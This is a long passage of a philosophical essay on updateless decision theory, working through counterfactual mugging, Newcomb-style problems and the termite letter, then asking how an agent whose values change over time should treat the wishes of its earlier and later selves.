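Suppose that, for one morning only, the walker has a neighbour who can predict her perfectly. If the sky is clear, he will give her a present worth 4, provided he predicts that she would have gone without her umbrella under a dark sky. By her prior, never taking the umbrella is now worth 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 9.4, while taking it only under a dark sky is still worth 8.9. So if the sky turns out dark, an updateless walker leaves her umbrella at home, even though she then has a 67.5% chance of getting soaked and no chance of a present. An updating walker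 takes the umbrella, because under a dark sky taking it is worth 8 and going without is worth 3.25.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case of this kind comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a completely honest being who can predict what anyone would do, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks a woman for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She hears of the arrangement only now. Omega will never return, and nothing else depends on her answer.

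If the prior gives heads and tails equal probability, a policy of paying on tails is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. For an agent who updates on tails, however, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An updateless agent pays, although she knows she will never receive the $10,000.

Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor for the policy of paying to be better than refusing. If Omega is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, paying has the higher expected value whenever that accuracy is above 50.5%.

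Agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse, although according to LessWrong both would have seen the value of agreeing before the toss. The causal theorist refuses because paying would only lose her $100. The evidential theorist already knows that the coin came up tails, so she would learn nothing good about it by paying. Both agents are dynamically inconsistent here, but for a different reason from the saver who spends her money. They want the same thing before and after the toss, and neither is drawn to a reward because it is close.

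The case also differs from Alex's vow to the play-pump charity. Alex overlooked something when making the vow, and drops the vow after learning it. Here the agent learns that the coin came up tails, but she had already planned to pay in exactly that case. The plan is attractive only to someone who doesn't yet know how the coin will land, so if she had known the result beforehand, she would have planned to refuse.

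If she had heard of the game in time, she could have committed herself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses to pay Omega. Even a causal decision theorist would sign it, and would then pay the $100 to avoid the larger loss. But in Nesov's problem she learns of the game too late to sign, so avoiding a penalty can't be her reason for paying.

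People disagree about whether she should pay. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop several of these theories, has suggested that most people would say yes if Omega were a regular part of the world and often asked such questions. But someone who expects to meet Omega many times has an ordinary reason to be a payer, because half of the later tosses will come up heads. People may not have the same intuition about a single encounter.

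One of Nesov's readers offers a more familiar example. A lottery has two tickets left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out when the seller calls, so your friend Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money. It loses, and Bob would like his money back. Another reader agrees that you owe it to him, but a third replies that you have a long friendship with Bob to look after. Bob also spent $100 on your behalf, while Omega spent nothing. And Bob would presumably have given you the winnings without first predicting whether you would repay him for a losing ticket.

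In a symmetrical version of the case, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. Someone who would pay on both sides ends up with $9,900 for certain, and someone who would refuse on both gets nothing. A causal decision theorist still refuses, because by the time Omega asks, her payment can't affect what she would have done on the other side. An evidential decision theorist may well pay, since paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails. This version shows that ignoring the other side of the coin can leave an agent worse off however the coin lands, whereas in Nesov's version someone who pays on tails is $100 poorer and nobody receives the gain that justifies her policy.

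### Cases where the policy affects what she sees

A prediction can also influence which observation an agent makes, so even o(w) is no longer fixed. These cases grew out of Newcomb's problem, in which she makes no useful observation before choosing. In the version Carlsmith (2021) describes in *Can you control the past?*, she can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Yesterday Omega put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Its predictions are almost always right.

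A causal decision theorist reasons that the box is already full or empty, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the chance that it's full. If she thinks that chance is 1%, for example, taking it alone is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. An evidential decision theorist takes one box, because doing so would mean that the million is almost certainly there. An updateless agent also takes one box, because by the prior a policy of taking one is worth about a million dollars and a policy of taking both is worth about a thousand. Carlsmith cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31% favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured one, and 47% gave some other answer.

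EDT and UDT recommend different choices when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the small box holds $1,000 and the large one holds either $10,000 or nothing. Omega fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and its predictions are right 99% of the time. The agent looks and sees the $10,000.

Now the evidential decision theorist takes both boxes too. She can see the money, so leaving the $1,000 would give her no further evidence about what the large box holds. Taking both gets her $11,000 and taking one gets her $10,000. But someone disposed to take both rarely sees a full box. By the prior, that policy is worth 0.01 × $11,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,100. A policy of leaving the small box when the large one is full, and taking the $1,000 when it is empty, is worth 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $9,910. An updateless agent therefore leaves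 the $1,000 when she sees a full box, as long as Omega is right more than about 53% of the time.

The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a close relative of UDT proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It defends taking both boxes, since a person looking at a full box is guaranteed $1,000 more if she does. The essay accepts that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves much richer, but denies that this makes them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a way of behaving is rational if it is good for the agent, and by that standard taking one box is rational. Carlsmith illustrates the opposing view with an Omega that pays millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio. That belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be a mistake.

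In Parfit's hitchhiker, the updateless choice looks more like ordinary decency. In the version in *UDT1.01*, an essay reviewing the theory's history, a woman is stranded in the desert. Omega will drive her to town only if it predicts that she will pay $10,000 once she is there. She is already safe when she reaches the bank, so under both CDT and EDT she keeps the money. Omega foresees this and leaves CDT and EDT agents in the desert. An updateless agent pays because, judged from her prior, a policy of paying saves her life for $10,000. She would also drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle if the billionaire judged her intention by predicting whether she would drink.

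An updateless agent sometimes refuses to pay. *UDT1.01* also describes a letter from Omega to a homeowner whose house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to treat. Omega, who had nothing to do with the termites, writes that either her house has termites or she will send Omega $100, but not both. Omega sends the letter only when this is true.

An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays the $100, because paying means she has no termites, while refusing means she faces a $10,000 bill. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. If her policy is to pay, she gets the letter whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time, and she loses $199 on average, $99 in payments and $100 from termites. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the letter only when she has termites, and she loses $100 on average. An updateless agent therefore refuses here, as does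 a causal decision theorist.

| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT | Value by the prior of UDT's policy | Value by the prior of the opposite policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | takes both | takes one | takes one | about $1,000,000 | about $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes, large one full | takes both | takes both | takes one | $9,910 | $1,100 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuses | refuses | pays | $4,950 | $0 |
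| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | refuses | refuses | pays | her life less $10,000 | death in the desert |
| The termite letter | refuses | pays | refuses | −$100 | −$199 |

UDT has the best score in every row because the last two columns measure each policy's expected value under the prior, which is what UDT tells agents to maximise. Someone who thinks a choice should be judged by what the agent knows when she makes it will reject that standard. They can agree with every number in the table and still take both transparent boxes.

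### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

*Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's case to March 2009. That August, Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which set out the first version of UDT before it had that name. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output. He treats each way the universe might be as a program that runs the algorithm at certain points. For each output it could return, the algorithm estimates how all of these programs would turn out, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai leaves the estimating to a "mathematical intuition" that he doesn't explain, and calls reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

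This algorithm never replaces its prior with new probabilities. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, which swaps heads and tails, it starts with $100. If it returns "give $100" when Omega asks, it ends with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. The difference between the two averages is $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure.

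The algorithm can still learn from experience. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm outputs a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of draws is to output the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. This is 1/2 before the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 before the second. An agent using Bayes's rule would give the same answers. A prediction's score in one order doesn't depend on what the algorithm would have predicted in another, so the sum splits up as it did for the walker.

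Dai assumed at first that an algorithm that picked the best output for each input would also carry out the best overall policy. In February 2010 he reported an apparent counterexample and a repaired version, UDT 1.1. The original became UDT 1.0. An agent using UDT 1.0 looks for the best output for the input she has received. An agent using UDT 1.1 looks for the best complete policy before she checks which input she has received.

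His counterexample was a game for two identical agents who want the same thing but receive different inputs. Suppose someone makes two copies of an agent and tells one that she is number 1 and the other that she is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 asks whether A or B is the better answer to "you are number 1", but that depends on what copy 2 will do. If she thinks copy 2 will reason as she does and reach the same answer, she expects to get nothing from either choice. If she breaks ties alphabetically, she picks A, and so does copy 2.

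Under UDT 1.1, each copy sets her number aside and lists the four policies. Two of them assign the same choice to both numbers and win nothing. The other two assign different choices and win $10 for each copy. There is again a tie, but now between whole policies, and both copies break it by picking the alphabetically first, "A if number 1, B if number 2". Then they look at their numbers, and the copy with number 1 chooses A and the other chooses B.

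UDT 1.0 can also leave an agent with a bad policy that she can't improve by changing only one act. Suppose a predictor is about to toss a coin, and after either result she can press a button or leave it alone. Whichever way the coin lands, he will give her $100 if she would press it after both results, $20 if she would press it after neither, and nothing if she would press it after only one. If the coin lands heads and she assumes that she would not have pressed the button on tails, leaving it alone gets her $20 and pressing it gets her nothing. The same is true on tails if she assumes that she would not have pressed it on heads. Under UDT 1.1, she compares all four policies and chooses to press the button after both results.

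*UDT1.01* compares the versions of an agent in different situations to players in a game. If they updated, they would have different aims, because each would care only about her own branch. Without updating they share an aim, but they can still settle into a Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another one. Dean's streak of late nights was such an equilibrium. If all his selves followed UDT 1.1 with the same prior, they would keep sensible hours, because that policy is best by the standard they share. UDT 1.1 could not help the saver's selves so easily, because they rank the outcomes differently.

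Comparing whole policies can take an enormous amount of calculation. With two possible observations and two possible acts at each step, an agent has 31 situations to plan for over five steps and about 2 billion policies to compare. Over ten steps, she has 1,023 situations, and the number of policies has 308 digits. *UDT1.01* points out that no shortcut works in every case, because a predictor could reward one particular policy and punish every other, and the agent would have to search for the rewarded one.

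### A prior and a past self

An updateless agent can seem to be honouring the preferences of an earlier self. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends a similar reading, in which the hard cases involve something like "cooperating with your past self" rather than a new theory of rational choice. The hitchhiker fits this description well, because a few hours before she reached the bank, she was in the desert and badly wanted her later self to pay.

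It doesn't fit the woman whom Omega asks for $100. She had never heard of the arrangement before the coin landed, so she has no earlier self who wanted her to pay. To get a prior that gives heads a probability of one half, she must now set aside what she knows about the toss. Carlsmith describes this as choosing from a position that "forgets" some of her present information. He suspects that good decision theories need such a position, but finds it extremely unclear which position to use and what policy it would favour.

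The policy an agent chooses under UDT can depend on which facts she forgets before choosing. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* showed this by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would refuse Omega. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two, and the chance that it will be No-mega is p. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. When Omega appears and asks for the money, an agent who forgets only how the coin landed will pay. If she also forgets which of the two she has met, and had thought them equally likely, she will refuse. She is following UDT in both cases, even if she never actually lacked the knowledge she forgets.

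An actual earlier self might also have committed her to something different. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader considers a causal decision theorist who foresees Newcomb's problem and can rewrite how she chooses. She would make herself take one box if Omega based its prediction on the rewritten version of her. If Omega had already made its prediction, rewriting herself couldn't change what was in the box, so she would leave herself disposed to take both. An updateless agent takes one box in either case. So a real predecessor's plans can be a poor guide to what UDT recommends, even when both selves want the same thing.

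UDT also assumes that the earlier and later selves want the same thing. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalises both versions of the theory. In each, whoever specifies the algorithm supplies a single utility function at the start, along with the possible inputs and outputs. The algorithm's observations can change its output but not its utility function. This assumption is harmless in counterfactual mugging, because the woman wants money both before and after the toss.

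The woman with the vow has no such common aim. If nobody is predicting her and the world is otherwise as she has always believed, the prior doesn't affect which policy is best. She gives the money to the cause if the formula uses her younger self's utilities, and keeps it if the formula uses her older self's. Setting aside everything she has learnt since she was 20 would not make her care about the cause again.

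## What an updateless agent does when its values change

An updateless agent who has settled on a prior may still not know which utility function to use once her values have changed. The woman with the vow has to choose between U₂₀, the one she had at 20, and U₄₀, the one she has at 40.

Standard decision theory also has trouble when an agent's values change. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) discusses one example, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls personally transformative experiences. These change a person's utility function, though they may teach her nothing new.

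The woman could use U₂₀ all her life, whatever utility function she has at each age, or some combination. Some changes in what people like don't require this choice. Schelling has no appetite after breakfast, but a single utility function can give a good dinner a high value at eight in the evening and none at nine in the morning. The choice arises when an earlier self wants something done at a later time and the self at that time doesn't.

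### The first self's values for ever

Dai's original algorithm keeps the utility function its programmer gave it. A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes an even simpler rule, that a machine should respond to any input with the output its creator would have listed for it, given unlimited time to write a complete table of inputs and outputs. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. A machine that follows this rule pays in counterfactual mugging, because a policy of paying was better for its creator when he wrote the program.

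Many agents would want something similar for themselves. Steve Omohundro imagines an artificial agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it to enjoy burning them. By the agent's original values, the alteration is a disaster. An agent can also have preferences about a time when she will no longer hold them. Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, points out that people buy life insurance to bring about events they won't be alive to want. Similarly, the woman at 20 could want the cause to have her money when she is 60, whatever she wants by then.

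But an agent's values sometimes give her reason to change them. In one of Macintosh's cases, a man with many marbles is tired of guarding them from a woman who has none and wants as many as possible. He will give her five if she comes to want exactly five, because then she will have no wish to steal more. Otherwise she gets nothing. Macintosh concludes that she should change her desire, using a pill or hypnotherapy if necessary. An updateless agent might get the five marbles without changing what she wants, if the owner would accept a reliable policy of not stealing.

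Macintosh then supposes that the owner will give her the five marbles only if she comes to hate marbles, and will make her keep them. He thinks she should still agree, even though she would end up with five marbles she hates. He holds that she must choose by the desires she has when she chooses, and by those desires five marbles are better than none.

All this concerns what the first self should want, but a later self has a different problem. If the first self succeeds in fixing her values, no later self disagrees with her, so there is no conflicting preference to honour. If she fails, the later self has her own utility function, and the first self's wish to prevent this gives the later self no reason to act against that function. The woman at 20 made a vow but did not fix her values, so her later self is in the second situation.

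It is also unclear which self counts as the first. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai considers a person who discovers that her observations have been changing her values. She could freeze her values as they are now, or decide that the changes were a mistake and restore her earlier values. On one model of selfishness that Dai discusses, a person starts out caring about everyone, so if she restored her original values she would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know which option she should choose.

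Dai was still undecided in 2024, when he discussed *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* with Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote it. Suppose DiGiovanni resolves that if UDT ever convinces him, he will follow it using the prior he has today. If it does convince him, he could reason that he would have made the same resolution at 15, with the prior he had then, had he known about the theory. Dai sees nothing to stop him from acting as if he had made it at 15. DiGiovanni replies that this would correct a mistake only from the perspective of a hypothetical earlier self, not from his present one. They were mainly discussing priors, but the same question arises for values. Another reader asks whether anyone would endorse giving their ten-year-old self the power to bind them.

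### Each self's own values

These questions don't arise if each self uses its own utility function. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered such a creature, whose goals change completely at midnight. On Monday it tries to create art and beauty, on Tuesday joy and happiness, and on Wednesday it may want something different again. Each day it pursues that day's goal rationally. Christiano thinks it's a matter of words whether this is one agent or a series of them.

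On Monday the creature would like to stop the coming change to its values, and probably would if it could. Christiano says that once the change has happened, on Tuesday, the creature has no special reason to reverse it.

Christiano accepts that Monday's self has a reason to prevent the change, since the creature would create far more beauty if it kept at it all week. That doesn't mean the creature is working against itself on Tuesday, because Tuesday's self doesn't want more beauty. Calling the creature unstable means that each self would like to alter the selves that come after it. Tuesday's self wants Wednesday's self to go on creating joy, and going back to Monday's art does nothing to bring that about. The fact that the two selves are made of the same cells doesn't affect the decision.

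Depending on the case, Tuesday's self might still have the kind of reason to help Monday's self that it could have to help a stranger. For instance, Monday's self might have predicted whether Tuesday's self would help and acted on the prediction. Christiano claims that the instability gives Tuesday's self no further reason to help.

If nobody is predicting anything, keeping the prior doesn't help Monday's self either. On Tuesday, an updateless agent judges policies by its current utility function, which gives art no value in any world.

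Macintosh takes a similar view of desires that a person doesn't have yet. He now wants to spend all his money on movies, but at fifty he will wish he had saved it for a house. He argues that he can't choose rationally by both preferences, because he would be choosing as if he preferred movies to a house and a house to movies. But weighting the two preferences on one scale, as Pettigrew does, gives a single consistent ranking. Macintosh also asks why it should matter to him now that he will later get something he doesn't now care about, and weighting doesn't answer that.

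The woman at 40 is in the same position as Tuesday's self. Her hope for her project gives her a reason to influence her 60-year-old self. If Christiano is right, she needs another reason to serve the wishes of her 20-year-old self.

### Whether an observation can change what someone wants

Christiano thinks that an ordinary observation can change a person's values, as midnight changes the creature's. This could apply even to the woman in counterfactual mugging, although she wants money both before and after the toss.

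Paul imagines that at seven in the morning he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at eight. There are two possible Pauls, one who will hear the bell and one who won't. If one of them has to stub his toe, he doesn't mind which. At 8:01, after hearing the bell, he would much rather it were the Paul who didn't hear it.

The natural reply is that he has learnt which world is real, and that he cared all along about what happens to him. So Christiano changes the case to one where both Pauls are real. At seven someone duplicates him and sends the copies to different cities, and a bell will ring in only one of the cities. Until eight, neither Paul knows which city he is in, and neither cares which of them stubs his toe. Then one hears the bell, and his preference shifts as before.

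Each copy may have cared only about himself from the start, without knowing which copy he was. But Christiano also considers the man before the duplication, who knows he is about to become two people and cares about both. Between the copying and the bell, he comes to care about only one. A critic could say that he always cared about the copy he was going to become, but Christiano doubts there is any fact about which copy that is. He concludes that either the man's preferences change, or they stay fixed on "the real me" and the meaning of that phrase changes. He thinks the difference is only semantic. He says this is true of himself and many other people, but allows that a rational mind could go on caring about every copy equally.

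A comment on *Where do selfish values come from?* describes a case in which such a shift reduces the total pleasure. Someone is about to copy an egoist, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the 2 units. But the chooser is an egoist too, so he takes the 1 unit for himself.

Christiano explains Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in the same way. In his version, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one, which holds $1,000, whatever she saw. An updateless agent leaves the small box even when she sees that the large one is empty. According to Christiano, before a person looks, she cares about all the versions of herself she might turn out to be, weighted by their probability. Once she sees the empty box, she stops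 caring about the versions who see a full one. If she then takes the $1,000, she is acting rationally on goals that her earlier self did not have, like the creature on Tuesday. So he thinks the apparent disagreement between EDT and UDT is better explained as a difference in what agents want.

Some algebra supports him. Suppose someone keeps her prior but, on observing o, stops caring about every world in which she would have observed something else. Her new utility function U_o equals U in the worlds where she observes o, and 0 in all the others. If her act doesn't affect which worlds those are, then

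Σ_w P(w) · U_o(w, a) = P(o) · Σ_w P(w | o) · U(w, a).

P(o) is the same positive number for every act, so the act that maximises the left side also maximises the sum on the right, which is what an updating agent maximises. In counterfactual mugging, a woman who stops caring about the heads world when she sees tails values paying at 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50 and refusing at $0, so she refuses, just as she would if she had updated. In 2011, Dai modelled selfishness as an agent of this kind, which stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations as it has.

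We therefore can't tell from her choices whether her beliefs or her wants changed. The economist Robin Hanson points out that many different pairs of probabilities and utilities produce the same choices. He separates the two by putting whatever concerns the world into the probabilities and whatever concerns the agent into the utilities. How a coin landed is a fact about the world, so by Hanson's rule the woman who sees tails has learnt something and wants what she wanted before. That also counts against Christiano's account of the boxes. His duplicated man is harder to classify, because he only learns which of two people he is.

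In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni says that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds. He can say this without admitting that his values changed, because before the coin toss either outcome might have been real, so he had to take both seriously. Dai finds this position puzzling. If someone only ever cared about the real world, her later self knows more about which world that is, so it is odd that her earlier self would want to overrule her. One answer is that this knowledge changes the later self's incentives. Once the hitchhiker has reached the bank, she does better by keeping her money, even though her values haven't changed.

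One of Christiano's readers corrects his account in another way. When an agent refuses the small box, she makes it more likely that the versions of herself who see the large box full exist, but she doesn't improve their prospects. So she might care how each of her possible selves fares and still take the $1,000, if she didn't mind which of them existed.

An altruist who wants money only to do good doesn't care which of two copies spends it, so after the bell she would still pay $1 to give her duplicate $2. If there is only one of her, her choice depends on whether she still cares about the people in the world that didn't happen. Christiano expects reasonable people to differ about this. His own altruistic preferences seem to him roughly stable in this respect, partly because he isn't certain that his world is the real one, and he tentatively uses UDT. But he no longer thinks stability gives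 people much reason to leave the $1,000. Someone whose concern has narrowed can take the money while admitting that her earlier self would have objected.

### A compromise between possible successors

Christiano thinks there is a good reason to prevent some changes of value. If someone's preferences will change at random into either A or B, he says, it would be worth paying to make them change into a suitable mixture of the two instead.

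Suppose that on Sunday a woman cares equally about planting trees (value A) and painting murals (value B). Overnight, a coin toss will send her to one of two towns. If it lands heads, she goes to a town with poor soil and plenty of bare walls, where she will come to care only about trees. This A-self can plant 4 trees or paint 10 murals. If it lands tails, she goes to a town with good soil and few walls, where she will come to care only about murals. This B-self can paint 4 murals or plant 10 trees.

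If she lets her values drift, the A-self plants 4 trees and the B-self paints 4 murals. She is equally likely to end up in either town, so on Sunday she can expect 2 trees and 2 murals. If she arranges to care equally about trees and murals in either town, she will paint 10 murals after heads and plant 10 trees after tails, so she can expect 5 of each.

| What happens in the two towns | Expected trees | Expected murals |
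|---|---|---|
| Each self serves only her own value | 2 | 2 |
| Both selves hold the equal mixture | 5 | 5 |
| Only the self in the heads town serves her own value | 7 | 0 |
| Only the self in the tails town serves her own value | 0 | 7 |

Judged from Sunday, the mixture serves both values better than drifting does. If she counts a tree and a mural as worth half a unit each, the mixture is worth 5 to her and drifting is worth 2, so she should be willing to give up as much as 3 units to secure it. Here she already wants the mixture, so she can get it by keeping her values as they are. Christiano thinks the boxes are similar because, before a person looks, her values are already a reasonable compromise among the people she might become, which makes the case for keeping them unusually strong. If the woman had cared only about music on Sunday, the mixture would have been worth nothing to her,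 and she would have had to look for a way to go on caring about music.

The compromise is easier to accept before the toss than after it. Suppose she did nothing on Sunday and is now in the heads town, caring only about trees. If she paints murals, she gives up 4 trees, and the 10 trees she would get in return are in a world where the coin landed tails. This is much like counterfactual mugging, and an A-self who has updated on heads will plant her trees.

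One reader suggests that the later selves may not need Sunday's help. They are probably similar enough that each can treat her own choice as evidence of the other's, so if they follow EDT, they can get the benefits of trade through correlated choices. This can work for an A-self who keeps the prior. Let q be the chance that the other self makes the same choice as she does. Helping gives her 5q expected trees, and refusing gives her 2 + 5(1 − q), so she does better to help if q is above 70%.

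But that calculation still uses a probability of one half for tails. An evidential decision theorist who has seen heads assigns it zero, so she learns from the correlation only what she would have done in a town she never went to. EDT alone would be enough if someone had copied her on Sunday and sent one copy to each town, because the other copy's trees would then be real.

The same reader also thinks that mutual gains are only a small part of what a person achieves by fixing her values. Mostly she moves resources from selves who are well placed to help to selves who are easy to help, and some of them end up worse off. Suppose the soil is poor in both towns, so that the B-self can paint 4 murals or plant only 1 tree. A woman who keeps caring about both will paint 10 murals after heads and 4 after tails. She can expect 7 murals and no trees, whereas drifting would have given her 2 of each.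 Sunday's self sees this as an improvement from 2 to 3.5. An A-self would not have agreed to it, because she would lose all her trees and get none in return. The reader still thinks the result seems fine overall, but whether it is depends on how Sunday's self compares the interests of the people she might become.

When the change is certain, there is no second possible successor to trade with. Suppose that on Sunday the woman cares only about trees and knows that tomorrow, in the town with good soil, she will care only about murals. Her successor would then paint 4 murals. If Sunday's self could give her successor an equal mixture of the two values, the successor would plant 10 trees instead, and nothing in any other world would make up for the 4 lost murals. Both values could gain if Sunday's self also did something for murals. But by tomorrow Sunday's self will already have done so or not,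 and the change in values alone gives her successor no reason to plant trees in return.

For the woman with the vow, any trade would be between the people she might have become by 40. Her position may seem closer to the coin toss because at 20 she couldn't be sure what she would want at 40, but her old cause would benefit only if one of those possible 40-year-olds still cared about it and would have supported the actual woman's project in exchange. The actual woman would also have to give weight to that other life after learning that she isn't living it. Nothing in her story suggests that such a bargain was available.

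### Whether to mould a later self

Hanson and Dai had argued about value change years before Christiano wrote. Hanson had proposed a standard for beliefs called pre-rationality, which a person meets if her beliefs match those of a hypothetical earlier agent who learns how she came by her prior. Dai asked whether the same standard should apply to values. If it did, all the people she might have been, including those with different genes, would need the same utility function, because in his view learning doesn't change an agent's utility function.

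Hanson thought the case for this was much weaker. He argued that beliefs shouldn't change when only the believer does, because they are about the world, whereas values are about the person, so it seems reasonable for them to change when she does. Dai objected that, under standard expected utility theory, someone whose values change will make inconsistent decisions at different times, and he had always considered consistency over time part of rationality. Hanson replied that such conflicts are unfortunate but "hardly irrational", since two people can have different preferences without either being irrational, and so can one person at two different times.

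The opposing claim was that anyone who could easily bind her future selves, and had no direct objection to doing so, would be irrational to let their preferences differ from her current ones. Hanson replied that a slave owner would likewise want to mould a slave to share his preferences exactly, if he could do it easily, and asked whether people should treat their future selves as slaves.

Dai's side then argued that even someone who cares about her future selves has no reason to let their preferences differ from hers, because some compromise set of preferences should make both her and them better off if it bound them all. This works if today's self cares only about trees and can plant 4 trees or paint 10 murals, while tomorrow's self cares only about murals and can paint 4 murals or plant 10 trees. If they both bind themselves to value trees and murals equally, they get 10 of each instead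 of 4. But if each could make 10 of what she wants or 4 of what the other wants, they would get 10 of each without any binding. So the argument depends on what each self can do, and it is stronger when they would otherwise undo each other's work, for example by felling trees to clear the view of a mural.

Hanson's comparison can also be made with a friend instead of a slave. A person could decline to mould a friend into sharing her preferences, even if it were easy, and nobody would call her irrational. One possible reply is that moulding the friend would wrong him, judged by his current preferences, while a future self has no preferences yet. That reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks, as Hanson apparently does, that the preferences of people who don't yet exist deserve respect.

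Christiano had suggested that an agent able to modify itself would adopt an efficient compromise among all its later copies. Dai raised a related problem, pointing out that the agent's decision determines what those copies want. If it locks in its values, the copies will all agree and there will be nobody to compromise with. He asked what would justify giving weight to the preferences they would otherwise have had. Christiano replied that he would resolve to go on caring about his copies after learning which one he was, but would not particularly want to undo earlier changes in his values. If an agent has an even chance of becoming A or B, he thought it relatively clear that it should give something up to get a mixture of the two. He was unsure that an agent should prevent other changes, unless it could do so with very little sacrifice.

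Another reader objected that locking in one's values looks a lot like brainwashing if the later selves are distinct agents. He thought both selves and people would cooperate better if they respected each other's preferences by default. Christiano mostly agreed. He thinks an inconsistent creature should respect the values of its predecessors and successors much as it respects those of other agents, and somewhat more so because they are similar to it. He leans towards accepting the kinds of change that human values have gone through over past millennia, and is more cautious about new kinds.

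The woman at 40 has little power to shape what she will want at 60. If she could shape it completely, she would still want the project herself at 60, so she would not need her older self to honour her past preferences.

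## Honouring predecessors so that successors honour you

The woman at 40 can't decide what she will want at 60, but she might be able to make her 60-year-old self more likely to heed her. One suggestion is that she can do this by heeding her 20-year-old self now.

### The argument from successors

The suggestion rests on four premises.

Premise 1: She wants her successors to give some weight to her present wishes, including any that they no longer share.

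Premise 2: Her successors will be in the same position towards her as she is towards her predecessors, and they will reason about it much as she does.

Premise 3: So they are more likely to honour her if she honours her predecessors.

Premise 4: This better chance of being honoured is worth more to her than honouring costs.

Conclusion: She has a reason to honour her predecessors, even if she cares nothing for what they wanted.

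This reason comes entirely from what she wants now. Fairness or gratitude towards the 20-year-old would give her a different kind of reason, since it would apply even if she had no successors.

A footnote to *What We Owe the Past* gives a version of the argument from Justis, who helped edit the essay. Justis imagines "a sort of meta promise" among all of a person's selves, under which later selves honour, up to a point, whatever earlier ones were strongly committed to. Each self gives the past some control over the present and in return gains some control over the future. A person who breaks too many old commitments will find it harder to make credible new ones. Justis calls this acausal trade, in which agents who cannot affect one another each do what the other wants because each expects the other to do the same. Chen loved the idea but avoided the term, partly because he wasn't sure he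 understood it.

Thoma's objection to deals between selves also applies to talk of a promise. In her example, someone goes to a conference in a beautiful city on the understanding that she will work in the evenings, but once there she prefers cocktails by the beach. Thoma objects to this deal between the earlier and later selves, just as she objects to resolute choice. If the selves are like two people, the later one never agreed to work, and if they are one person, that person has changed her mind.

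Both points concern what a later self owes an earlier one. The argument from successors works even if the woman owes the 20-year-old nothing. She could honour the 20-year-old as she might tend a stranger's grave, hoping that others will one day tend hers.

However, the point about changing one's mind also casts doubt on premise 1. Thoma used to dislike driving, and when she came to like it she dropped her plans to avoid it. While she still disliked it, she presumably didn't want her later self to avoid driving even if she came to enjoy it. A person gains nothing if her later self acts on a wish like that after losing it. Premise 1 is true only of wishes that a person wants fulfilled even if she stops having them. At 20, the woman wanted her vow kept even if she changed her mind, and she now has to decide whether she wants the same for her project.

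Several of Chen's readers object that past selves are gone, so nothing anyone does now can improve their lives. None of the premises mentions a benefit to the 20-year-old, so this objection doesn't count against the conclusion. It could be a problem for premise 1, though, because the 40-year-old self will also be gone by age 60, and it may seem odd for her to want a favour that comes too late for her to enjoy.

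One answer is that a wish can be fulfilled without anybody feeling satisfied. The woman at 40 wants the project to continue when she is 60, and her wish is fulfilled if it does. Another reader says she is happy now because she knows her partner would carry on certain projects of hers if she died, and that he would find it hard to convince her of this if it weren't true. The woman at 40 might enjoy a similar confidence in her successor, if she had grounds for it.

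### How much difference honouring has to make

Premise 4 depends on amounts, which a simple model can make explicit. Its numbers are only an illustration. Honouring a predecessor costs a self c, measured by her own present values, and being honoured is worth b to her. She will have a successor with probability s. Let d be the chance that this successor honours her if she honours her predecessor, minus the chance if she does not. She should honour her predecessor if

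s · d · b > c.

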